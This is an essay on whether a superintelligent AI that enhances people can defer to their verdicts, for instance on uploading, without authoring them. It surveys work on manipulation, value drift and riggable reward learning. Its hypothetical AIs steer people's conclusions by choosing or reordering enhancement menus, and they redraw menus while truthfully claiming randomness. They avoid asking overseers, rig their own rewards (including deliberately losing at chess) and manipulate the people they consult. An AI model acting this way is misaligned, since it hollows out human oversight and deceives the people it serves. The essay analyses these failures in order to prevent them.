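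They could avoid this by treating competence as a minimum, as Dworkin does, so that exceeding it brings no extra authority. Ruth's better judgment would then give her no authority over her neighbours, and the AI's would give it none over her. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (Gentzel, 2023) defends unenhanced people against Wikler on classical liberal grounds, but accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of those who are not competent.

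But Wikler's example of the farm and the city suggests that the minimum competence required depends on the society. Whether someone is competent to sign a contract depends on how complicated contracts are. An AI that redesigned law, money and medicine for enhanced minds could make everyone else incompetent without changing their brains, and then cite their incompetence as a reason not to consult them. To keep them part of the authority, it would have to keep the important decisions in a form they could follow, even if enhanced people found this slow.

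Wikler's argument is about competence. Whether enhanced people would also matter more morally is a separate question, and Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that they would not. As Agar (2012) explains, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A person can become stronger or cleverer, but there is no moral status above being a person. On this view, a superintelligence that counted as a person would have the same moral status as Ruth's neighbour.

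Agar disagrees, and thinks that "post-persons", with a higher moral status than persons, are possible but that it would be bad to create them. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that philosophers who base moral status on respect are committed to giving radically enhanced people a higher status. If greater mental capacities give persons a higher moral status than other animals, Buchanan needs to explain why even greater capacities could never raise it further. If Agar and Terrill are right, an AI that chose whom to enhance would also be choosing whose interests counted most.

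Buchanan's threshold would rule that out, but it wouldn't guarantee anyone a vote. A child is a person with full moral status, but adults still decide where the child goes to school. Wikler's guardians could agree that their unenhanced neighbours matter as much as they do, and still make their neighbours' decisions for them out of concern.

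## When does an enhancement improve someone's judgment, and when does it replace it?

Suppose the AI enhances Ruth so that she can use her say well. It needs to know whether a particular change has improved her judgment or replaced it with a different one, and her approval afterwards won't settle that. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. You consider yourself an altruist, and you are dismayed to learn that it would convert you too. Reading it might brainwash you, or it might show you a better way to live, but in either case you would certainly say afterwards that it had shown you a better way to live.

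He also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to think that being in it is the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Travel, good food and love produce weaker signals of the same kind. Many things now matter more to you than pleasure, but after a few sessions they wouldn't. The machine may have addicted you in a way you are happy with, or it may have shown you how good an experience can be.

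Carlsmith isn't sure there is an answer in either case. Predicting the outcome doesn't help, because you can know exactly what you would think after reading a book and still not know whether to read it.

### Would any message have worked as well?

An influence looks suspicious if it would have worked regardless of its content. Carlsmith's example is Bob, an orator so fiery that he can convince people of anything. If Bob persuades you that everyone should leave biological life and upload their minds, your agreement is no evidence that they should. An AI could check for this kind of influence by predicting whether the person would have agreed with the opposite view if the same adviser had argued for it just as hard. If so, the person's opinion came from the adviser's skill. This check would also detect the effect of a drug that makes people believe whoever is talking to them.

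But people form some of their deepest attachments this way. A child raised in another family or town would have loved that one instead, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the child's love illegitimate.

The egoist novel passes the test because its effect depends on its subject. The same author might not convert anyone to stamp collecting. The bliss machine also passes, because bliss is the only thing it can teach people to value.

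The reasoning behind the test is also weaker for values than for facts. A method of persuasion that works equally well for truths and falsehoods is no guide to the truth, but that objection doesn't apply to values if, as Carlsmith assumes here, there is no independent truth about them.

### Through reasons or directly on the brain

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in "Crimes Against Minds" (2014) that the law protects people's bodies much better than their minds. They proposed a right to mental self-determination (Douglas and Forsberg 2021) and distinguished indirect interventions, which reach someone through the senses, from direct ones such as drugs and electrodes. You can weigh an argument and reject it, but you can't weigh a pill's effects in the same way once you have swallowed it. The distinction matters because it tracks how much control a person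 has over what an influence does to them.

Whether an influence is physical or mental doesn't determine whether it improves someone's judgment or replaces it. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, a reply to Bublitz, agree with him that every intervention, including talk therapy, first acts physically on the brain. Some influences through the senses also leave people very little control. For example, a cult can work on its members for months using only words, hunger and lack of sleep.

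In *Neuroethics and the extended mind*, Levy (2011) argues that how an enhancement changes someone's thinking doesn't matter in itself. People's thinking already depends on things outside their heads, such as schooling and notebooks, so he would judge any change to it by its benefits and drawbacks. By that standard, using a drug to steady Ruth's attention while she follows a long argument is no worse than giving her a quiet room.

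Levy seems right about abilities, since nearly everyone counts a better memory as a benefit, however it came about. His principle is less useful when the effect is a change of values, because people disagree about whether such a change is good. Egoists, for example, will approve of the novel's effects.

Douglas takes a position between these in *Protecting Minds* (2026). He defends a right against some actions that change people's minds through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. The clearest violation is altering someone's brain without their consent. But whether someone has wronged Ruth by violating this right is a separate question from whether her judgment has survived. If she consented to an implant that permanently fixed her opinion on uploading, nobody would have wronged her, but there would still be no point in asking her opinion afterwards.

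It can also be hard to say whether someone has responded to a reason. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give the money away, even though he wouldn't have learned a new fact. Someone who thinks he ought to donate will say that picturing the lives made him take seriously a reason he already had, and someone who doesn't will say that it played on his feelings.

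The most useful question an AI could take from this debate is probably whether an enhancement first changed Ruth's ability to think, with any new values coming later for reasons she can give, or changed her values first, with the reasons coming afterwards. The attention drug gives her no reason to want anything, but it may let her notice reasons she had missed, and her values may then change because of them. The antidepressant that made volunteers more willing to spare strangers a shock seems to have changed their values without their first noticing new reasons. The question doesn't settle the case of the egoist novel, since its readers can give plenty of reasons.

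### Would she object if she knew how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test based on a value's history. Roughly, a value is someone's own if they would not reject the process that produced it after learning how it worked and thinking it over clearly. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would give up her passion if she realized that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Her passion fails this test, which explains what is wrong with it. Any enhancement that works only as long as the AI doesn't reveal how it works also fails.

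Readers of the egoist novel know exactly what changed them, and they don't mind. Users of the bliss machine can study its reward signals in detail and still be grateful for them. Christman adds that the reflection must not itself be a product of manipulation, which deals with ordinary brainwashing. But an enhancement is supposed to change how someone reflects, so the AI would first have to determine whether that change was an improvement, which is the question the test was meant to answer.

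The test can also reject too much. Suppose a man became kind because he envied his popular brother. He may be embarrassed to learn this, but his kindness could still be his own and respond to other people's needs. The philosopher John Doris holds a related view, that we fail to act as agents when processes we wouldn't endorse cause our behaviour. Levy (2018) replies in *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too* that such processes can be how we keep track of reasons, and that what matters is what we *should* endorse. Levy's version can count the envious brother's kindness as his own, but an AI using it would need its own view about which processes people should endorse, so it would be relying on its own judgment of Ruth's reasoning rather than on Ruth's judgment.

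### The freedom to turn back

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values really do change over a lifetime and that AI is increasingly able to influence how they change. An AI should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Ammann takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy. Just as an election can be legitimate whoever wins, a change of values can be legitimate whether or not the new values are good.

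In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley never looks for jazz, but a recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about it. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't, although they end up with the same taste. Ammann argues that this is because Daniel directs the process himself and can slow, stop or redirect it at any time. Finley's case falls in between.

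This account explains well what is wrong with the bliss machine if each session makes it harder to leave. It gives less reason to object to the novel, which any reader can put down.

One objection is that some worthwhile changes can't be interrupted. A reader compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that the standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, but thinks the loss is worth it because abandoning legitimacy could lead to much worse. Nobody can turn back from uploading that destroys the brain once the scan has begun, so by this standard it would be suspect even for someone who had wanted it for years.

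The freedom to stop also has a limit, since it protects only people who might still want to stop. If the AI leads Ruth, like Joe, through small approved steps, she may soon stop caring about whatever would have made her halt. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete theory, and plans to test it next on parenting and education, where adults change children's values without waiting for the children to take charge.

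### Asking other people what counts as wiser

All these tests examine how a change happened. Another approach is to describe the change to people who haven't undergone it and ask whether it looks like a gain in wisdom. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics.

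They began by defining a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need one that is open, but you may value one where you can talk intimately. In a given context, one value is *wiser* than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. For example, the new value might clarify what mattered about the old one or balance it against other things that matter.

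Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might get: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from a user who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters carried. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices that person had made. Ninety-seven per cent ended up with a description of a value.

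GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. When most of those asked said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result was a *moral graph* with 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow runs from giving people a list of viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words.

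The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If some people think value A is wiser than B, and others think C is wiser than A, C also gains from A's support. Women who had considered an abortion named "Informed Autonomy" most often, in 22 per cent of 60 conversations. As more people took part, that value rose to the top under PageRank, though it slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging because nobody had specified whose experience was relevant, but the result covers only one value on one question.

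The arrows formed only one small loop, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The participants had not lived through the changes they were judging, so their answers avoid self-ratification. An AI could describe a proposed change in Ruth's values to her neighbours and ask whether they recognize it as progress. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could add new values and arrows for humans to check.

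However, GPT-4 wrote the stories, and it was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers say that more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. A good writer could tell a moving story about a woman who reads the egoist novel and sees that she had been looking after everyone else to avoid her own life, and could also tell one in which the change goes the other way. The votes were also spread thinly, since 500 people reading three stories each gives about 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average.

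An orderly graph also doesn't show that anyone holds the values in that order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether AI models' choices between moral values fit any ranking. Pooling a model's answers produced a consistent order, but that order matched none of the individual sets of choices. An AI could therefore add consistent new arrows to the graph without having weighed the values against each other.

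It would also need an accurate picture of what people value to begin with. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared the values a chatbot inferred from casual conversations with people's answers to a standard survey. The two agreed moderately (rank correlation of about 0.58). In a blind comparison, three-quarters of participants thought the survey described them better.

Later work has mostly developed the theory. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's values, so that the systems can distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation. One suggestion is to accept a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect for the listener. They call this kind of approach "still mostly theoretical".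 A project page on the funding site Manifund promised a model trained on a moral graph, but no results seem to have appeared. In *Model Integrity and Character*, the Meaning Alignment Institute, where the graph's inventors worked, has since argued for giving AI models a trustworthy character instead of training them to comply with rules. That might make an AI a better adviser, but it doesn't give the AI a way to recognize when the person it advises has become wiser.

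### Values outside familiar conditions

Even a change that passed every test could leave Ruth a worse judge of her own situation. In 2018, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, described two problems he thought the field was neglecting. One was that a well-intentioned AI might accidentally corrupt human values.

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may mistake a panda for a gibbon after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. They developed in a narrow range of conditions, and outside it the judgments people base on them may be essentially random. If an AI gives people a great deal of power very quickly, or puts them in very strange situations, their moral development may not keep up.

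People's feelings about death and loyalty developed in a world where nobody could make a thousand copies of themselves. An upload deciding whether deleting one of their copies is murder may have a strong intuition, but nothing in human experience has tested it.

An AI could make this worse by optimizing hard for people's approval. If it searches a vast number of possible futures for the one people like best, it is also searching for the one whose merits they most overestimate. Dai adds that an AI asked for moral arguments might, without any intent to deceive, produce some that are wrong and extremely persuasive.

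A reader asked how values could be mistaken in this way. When a classifier mislabels a panda, we can check the label against the panda, but a person's values seem to be the standard themselves. Dai answered that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as someone's real values and try to maximize it. That is persuasive when the answers are random and would change with the wording or the time of day, but less so for users of the bliss machine, who give the same answer every time.

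The reader also thought that a superintelligence would see this danger as well as Dai could, and would avoid it. Dai replied that an AI might not try very hard to avoid the danger if the people it served were less worried about it. Even a careful AI would face many choices that it couldn't settle without asking its user, and it might not know how to ask without corrupting the user's values. If it were too cautious to ask, it could do very little.

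Dai also raised the problem of deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve someone else. He thinks attackers have the advantage, because they can easily check whether a target has adopted the values they wanted, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Someone who is certain of their values can block outside messages, but someone who still hopes to learn can't do that without giving up their own moral growth.

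### Does reasoning travel better than intuition?

Another AI safety researcher accepted much of this as a description of intuition, saying that quick judgments of value would probably be "horribly wrong anywhere outside of current environments". But people can also reason explicitly, notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and stop trusting their first reaction. Reasoning has already worked far from the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. If that is right, an enhancement that strengthens reasoning should make people safer as their circumstances get stranger.

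Dai agreed that people with enough time and friendly company might eventually reason their way to correct judgments, though perhaps only a few who were especially good at it. He also agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both may be wrong in the same direction, as happens when people reason towards what they already want to believe, or people may be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He gave Nazism and cults as examples of humans getting past these defences in other people, which a superintelligence would be far better at doing. The other researcher conceded that very persuasive bad arguments probably exist.

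The best evidence that reasoning stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions comes from subjects like physics, where a bad theory eventually leads to a failed prediction. Moral reasoning has a much weaker check of this kind. People often reject a moral argument because its conclusion seems monstrous, and then look for the mistake, so their intuitions help catch errors as experiments do in physics. Uploading could improve someone's reasoning while moving them into conditions where those intuitions no longer apply. They would then follow longer arguments with fewer reliable intuitions to alert them to mistakes.

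## Does choosing which enhancements to offer decide the verdict?

Even if every enhancement improves Ruth's judgment and she accepts each one freely, the AI still chooses which ones to offer. Different enhancements can move her toward different answers, even when all of them are real improvements. A better memory might show Ruth how much of her life she has already lost, and make her keener to have a mind that an engineer can back up. A finer sense of taste and touch might make her more attached to having a body. Neither would deceive her, and each would help her appreciate one side of the question.

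### Twenty improvements and time for ten

Suppose there are twenty such enhancements. Ten of them each move Ruth one point towards saying yes to uploading, and the other ten each move her one point towards no. She starts at 0, which means undecided, and has time for ten before the AI asks for her verdict. If *k* of those ten favour yes, she ends at

k − (10 − k) = 2k − 10.

If the AI drew the ten at random, she would usually end near 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. She would lean towards yes a third of the time, lean towards no a third of the time, and stay exactly undecided the rest of the time. If the AI selected the ten, it could move her as far as −10 or +10.

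An AI can pick ten enhancements from twenty in 184,756 ways. This gives it about 17.5 bits of choice (log₂ 184,756), where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Determining a yes-or-no verdict takes only one bit, so the AI has far more freedom than it needs to do so.

The AI could get a yes from Ruth with only a slight imbalance in what it offers. Six enhancements that favour yes and four that favour no would leave her at +2, as would 24 per cent of random draws, so nobody who examined her record alone could tell selection from luck. If the AI did this for everyone, the whole population would say yes, and only a comparison across many people would reveal the pattern.

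Yudkowsky considers a similar temptation for the programmers of CEV, who might look at what their design would produce and try another if they disliked it. He would allow them at least three tries, which he equates to "1.6 bits of influence over the future" (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), but thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. He calls searching for the solution that suits oneself gerrymandering.

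Suppose the AI draws a menu for Ruth at random, predicts her verdict, and draws again if the prediction isn't yes. The chance of a yes is 33 per cent with one draw, 70 per cent with up to three, and 99.8 per cent with up to sixteen. The AI could still truthfully tell her that it had drawn her menu at random.

The AI's power over Ruth's verdict depends on how firm her initial opinion is. If she started at +5, only about one random menu in 87 would turn her against uploading, though an AI that chose the menu carefully could still do it. And if only two enhancements favoured each side and the other sixteen had no effect on the question, no menu could change her mind. The menu matters most when people have no firm opinion, and few people have a firm, informed opinion about uploading because nobody has lived as an upload.

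### When the order decides

Even if the AI offers every enhancement, it can influence the verdict by choosing the order. Suppose Ruth would welcome either of two upgrades, one that sharpens abstract reasoning and one that deepens her feeling for her own body and for the people around her. If she gets the reasoning upgrade first, she comes to think that the feeling upgrade would cloud her judgment, so she declines it and favours uploading. If she gets the feeling upgrade first, she thinks the reasoning upgrade would make her emotionally detached, so she declines it and prefers to stay as she is.

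The AI offered Ruth both enhancements and respected her refusal, but it decided the result by choosing which to mention first. Asking her afterwards whether the order was right would not help, because she would say that it was, whichever order the AI had chosen.

The AI could offer both enhancements and let the person choose between them. That would be better, but she would have to choose before she had the abilities she needed to understand the drawbacks of each. She would also depend on the AI's descriptions, and even accurate descriptions can make one option more vivid than the other.

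### Causing a verdict and writing it

Teachers, friends and books all affect what people conclude, but we don't usually say they wrote the conclusion. Here, an AI *causes* a verdict if a different menu of enhancements would have led to a different one. It *authors* the verdict if it chose the menu because it would lead to that verdict.

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised an example in 2006 that separates the two. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows both well enough to predict it. So she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think the matter over and do what brings the event about. She never interferes with him again.

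De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), explain how philosophers use such cases. Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for his act. He also seems no different from anyone else in a deterministic universe, so perhaps nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Some philosophers reply that Ernie is responsible. Others look for a difference between him and ordinary people, and some of them find it in how his act relates to Diana.

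A variation makes that last reply harder to defend. In it, a gentle woman named Natalie wakes up with a murderer's values after an electromagnetic storm passes over her house, and she kills her neighbour. If she isn't responsible either, then a lack of responsibility can't depend on there being a manipulator, because nobody manipulated her.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer argues the other side in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions don't affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. If he is right, an enhanced Ruth could be fully responsible for her vote even though the AI had planned it.

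But deferring to someone requires more than her being responsible for her verdict. Even if Ernie is as responsible as anyone has ever been, Diana settled that the event would happen, so she couldn't sensibly say that she had left the matter to him. Similarly, Ruth's verdict might be entirely her own and still place no limit on the AI, because the AI would have produced a different verdict if it had preferred one. The storm that changed Natalie caused her values but didn't author them, because it had no preference about what she would do.

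Mele also considered a version in which Diana is "stark raving mad", and so not responsible for what she does. She would still have picked the outcome. So what matters here is whether an AI's choice of which enhancements to offer depended on what the verdict would be, not whether the AI is a moral agent.

### Old birds and conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis feared the same kind of power in human hands. He argued that humanity's supposed power to remake itself is really the power of some people to make others what they please. If one generation could shape its descendants by eugenics and scientific education, everyone born later would be what Lewis called "patients of that power". They might inherit wonderful machines, but the earlier generation would already have determined how they would use them.

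Educators have always tried to shape the young, and Lewis was glad that they had mostly failed. Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but real mothers, nurses and children were too obstinate to go along with such plans. An AI that could predict how each person would respond to each enhancement would meet much less of this protective resistance.

Lewis thought the greater difference was in the teacher's own position. Traditional teachers wanted to produce a certain kind of person, but they were bound by the same moral standard they taught, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The people he called Conditioners would not be bound by that standard, and would decide what sort of conscience to produce. They couldn't appeal to duty in deciding this, because they would also be deciding whether people should go on feeling duty.

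An AI that defers to humans looks unlike a Conditioner because it didn't choose its standard, which is whatever the people it serves conclude. But if its menu of enhancements produces those conclusions, the standard is again a product of the process it is supposed to guide. The AI would be more like Lewis's old bird if it chose enhancements before it knew which verdict Ruth and her neighbours would reach, using a measure of good thinking they already accepted.

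Lewis would not have been satisfied with that, since he believed only objective values could stand above both ruler and ruled. Someone who rejects objective values can still accept part of his argument. A standard can bind the AI if it comes from outside the AI's own choices, whether or not it is objectively true.

### Would the menu have been the same?

This suggests testing for authorship by asking whether the AI would have offered the same menu if it had predicted the opposite verdict. For the twenty enhancements, this means reversing the AI's predictions, so that it expects those it thought would favour yes to favour no. If it would still offer the same menu, it wasn't choosing the menu for the sake of the answer.

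Diana fails the test because she would have made a different zygote. An AI passes if it offers the medically safest enhancements first or draws a single menu at random. It fails if it keeps drawing menus until it predicts a yes, even though chance produced every menu it considered.

An AI can also fail the test without doing anything. Suppose it prefers a yes, predicts that the ordinary menu will lead to one, and leaves the menu alone, but would have intervened if it had predicted a no. It rightly fails, because Ruth's neighbours could never have reached a no, however freely they seemed to deliberate.

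In other cases the test is too strict. If an AI predicted that a certain combination of upgrades would make nearly everyone ask to die, it should withdraw that combination, just as a doctor stops a drug that makes patients suicidal. But that would fail the test, because the AI would be changing the menu in response to a predicted answer. We could allow an exception when the answer is a symptom of damage, but an AI convinced that biological life is a mistake might regard every "no" as a symptom. The exception would be safe only if people had agreed on what counts as a symptom before anyone knew which menu produced which verdict.

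The test can also miss the real source of the verdict. Designers might try a thousand rules for choosing menus, keep the one that leads people to say yes, and build an AI that applies it blindly. The AI would pass the test even though its designers would fail it. Training could have the same result without anyone intending it. If developers reward an AI when people end up approving of what it does, training will strengthen whatever selection habits lead to approval, even if the finished AI never considers the verdict.

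A verdict can also pass the test without being representative of what Ruth would think after other improvements. The ten cheapest enhancements might happen to be the ten that move her towards yes. An AI that started with the cheapest would then take her to +10, even if it didn't care where she ended up. Her answer would depend on which enhancements she was offered, although nobody had dictated it.

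### Why an AI might steer

An AI built to learn its goals from people may have a reason to influence what it learns, even if nobody gave it a preference about uploading. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed how this can happen by imagining an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right.

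The agent weights each possible set of values by the probability that it is the correct one. If it doesn't ask, it values cakes and deaths equally, so it causes three deaths and scores

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

If the agent doesn't know how the programmers will answer, it expects asking to score 1 half the time and 3 half the time. That averages 2, which is better than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it asks. But if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake", asking is certain to score 1, which is worse than 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and it kills three people even though it knows the programmers would have said "cake".

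If cakes were the easier option, the same agent would give up something of value to get an answer. According to Armstrong, a clever agent could influence the reply by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, phrasing the question ambiguously, or picking hypothetical cases that lead people to generalize in the direction it prefers. An AI that can enhance people could also change how they think before they answer.

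He proposes a condition that would remove the incentive in simple cases. Let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct set of values. For every u and every action *a* open to the agent,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

The agent can still learn from an answer, but no action may change what it expects to believe on average. If it knows that asking would convince it of something, it should be convinced already. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics".

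Even this condition leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. If its programmers are about to tell it that the harder option is the right one, it will avoid hearing them. Their message wouldn't violate the condition, because it would leave the odds of cake and death at one half each. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as which option is easier.

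### From learning the answer to choosing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem more generally. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the reply as final. Being a banker earns 10 points if banking is the right goal, but being a doctor earns only 1 point if medicine is the right goal.

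If the child knows that the parents agree, but not what they think, asking either one just reveals their opinion. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. If the parents may disagree and the child has no idea who favours what, the process is influenceable but *unriggable*, because the choice of parent can determine the answer but the child can't use it to aim for banking. The process is *riggable* if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", because the child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

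In symbols, let R be a possible goal, h the complete record of what the AI has done and observed, and ρ the rule by which it learns its goal from that record. Let μ be a way the world might be, and ξ the AI's initial beliefs about which world it is in. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η fixes the probability of each goal from the world alone, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

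The record then matters only as evidence about the world. For the weaker condition, let e(h) be the average of the possible goals after record h, each weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, from any record h′ the AI might have reached so far,

Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every plan π.

We can replace the parents with two menus of enhancements. If both menus would lead Ruth to the same verdict, offering either one reveals what she would think on reflection. If they would lead to different verdicts but the AI can't tell which leads where, its choice influences her, but it can't steer her toward a particular verdict. Once it can tell, it can pick her verdict. The last two cases differ only in how much the AI knows, so a superintelligence that got better at predicting people would make an unriggable process riggable without anyone changing the rules.

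Unriggability isn't a complete safeguard either. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it will get a reward if it wins with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it scores when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns the reward, so the process counts as unriggable. But the AI reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

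A check on a population's votes could miss something similar. An AI might steer the people it could upload with few resources towards yes, and steer an equal number of others towards no. The total would look the same as with random menus, even though the AI had picked each person's answer to suit itself.

Riggable processes can also lead an AI to do things that are certain to make everyone worse off. Suppose the child loses a point by asking the mother, whatever the right career is. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point available after asking the father. Similarly, an AI that found uploads easier to satisfy might put Ruth through a tiring and pointless course of upgrades to get permission to upload her.

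Armstrong and colleagues also tested simple learning agents on a small grid with a parent on each side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to ask neither of them. Because it hadn't asked, it still gave banking half the weight, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. By the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, while reaching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

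Their remedy is to tie the AI's goal to something it can't affect. An AI told to follow whatever instructions will be in an envelope in an hour can write them itself. If it is told instead to follow whatever *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by tampering. For Ruth, this would mean acting on what she would have concluded if the AI had never offered her anything. That protects her verdict from the AI but also loses the benefit of enhancing her.

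The paper concludes that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires people to work out a great deal in advance. People who are still reflecting and changing their minds can't do that. If the superintelligence continues to defer to them, and not just to a fixed record of their past opinions, some opportunity to influence them will remain.

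### A weather vane on a moving car

Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, described a danger besides steering. He compared an AI aligned with human values to a self-driving car programmed to drive wherever a weather vane on its front points. The vane is supposed to show the wind's direction, but a moving car makes its own wind. In an earlier essay, he used the similar example of a vehicle that steers by a magnetic compass and might end up driving in small circles because its own magnetic field moves the needle.

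A stable goal gives people's values little protection. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with a fixed goal has a reason not to change it. But if the goal is to give people what they value, it stays the same when their values change, just as someone who always wears the latest fashion keeps the same aim while their clothes change. The AI might even achieve its goal best if people came to want something simple and easy to provide.

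Such a system can behave in many ways. Suppose that people lean towards uploading by 0.1 points, perhaps only by chance. The AI responds by making uploaded life a little more attractive, and this raises their lean by 10 per cent a year. After fifty years, it is

0.1 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11.7.

A slight initial lean would have become a conviction. If the AI's response reduced the lean each year instead, people would settle near 0. Dearnaley thinks a real society would be far more complicated, and that its values might swing back and forth, change unpredictably, or drift away and never return.

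He considered several ways to deal with the drift in values and found problems with all of them. Values measured just before superintelligence would come from people who had never had to think seriously about uploading. Asking what people would value in a world without AI means predicting a society very different from the real one. Averaging values over many years would only slow the drift.

One reader objected that an aligned superintelligence would notice all this and fix people's ultimate values in place, while letting them learn better ways to achieve them. In this reader's view, learning better ways is usually good, and changing ultimate values almost never is. Dearnaley answered that people can't say which of their values are ultimate, and that human genes don't seem to encode the distinction either. For instance, a liking for parks with a few trees may once have helped people survive,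 but people now enjoy such parks for their own sake. The AI would therefore have to decide which values count as ultimate before fixing them, and that choice could also determine the verdict.

An AI in this loop might pass the test for authorship, because it could respond to every change in people's wishes without favouring any verdict. People could still end up with an outcome that neither they nor the AI had chosen.

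### Seven steps that each looked right

Drift is hardest to object to when people approve of every stage. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, Armstrong (2013) imagines what his own extrapolated volition might become. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic, so Armstrong 2 makes himself care about all humans equally, and about animals more than before. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than other creatures that can feel, so he starts to care about them all equally. Armstrong 4 notices that nobody can say exactly which creatures can feel, so he extends his concern to every living thing.

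The boundary between living and non-living things is also unclear, so Armstrong 5 decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. Armstrong 6 sees beauty everywhere and values everything that exists. Armstrong 7 is then in turmoil because animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He concludes that he should destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing happens.

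Each Armstrong became what the previous one wanted to be, but the original gives the last one's values no credit for having developed from his own. Now that he knows where the process leads, he would change it. In his view, you can rely on your ideal self to act well without relying on the ideals it would go on to adopt several stages later.

Yudkowsky replied that if one showed an AI this sequence as an example of what not to do, the AI would ask which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbade it. Another reader imagined admitting to being too stupid to answer and asking the AI for a small upgrade, only for the AI to ask for a general rule about which upgrades are safe. Readers also disagreed about where the sequence went wrong. One rejected the first step because "more altruistic" is too vague to preserve anyone's values, while another rejected only the last because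 the earlier ones had reasons behind them.

One reader raised a serious objection to letting the original Armstrong (Armstrong 1) reject the path because of where it ends. The reader compared him to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women would be next, and thought that Armstrong 1 has no say over the conclusion until he has followed all the arguments. Horror at the conclusion is some evidence of a mistake along the way, and in this case the weak arguments at several steps are better evidence. But people in 1800 would have felt a similar horror at changes that nearly everyone now accepts.

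Such sequences are more worrying when an AI chooses which enhancements to offer. Suppose that at each of seven stages Ruth would be equally happy to take either of two next steps. There are then 2⁷ = 128 paths, and she would endorse every step on each of them. Her approval rules out the steps she would refuse, but an AI that chose between the steps she would accept could lead her to any of 128 outcomes.

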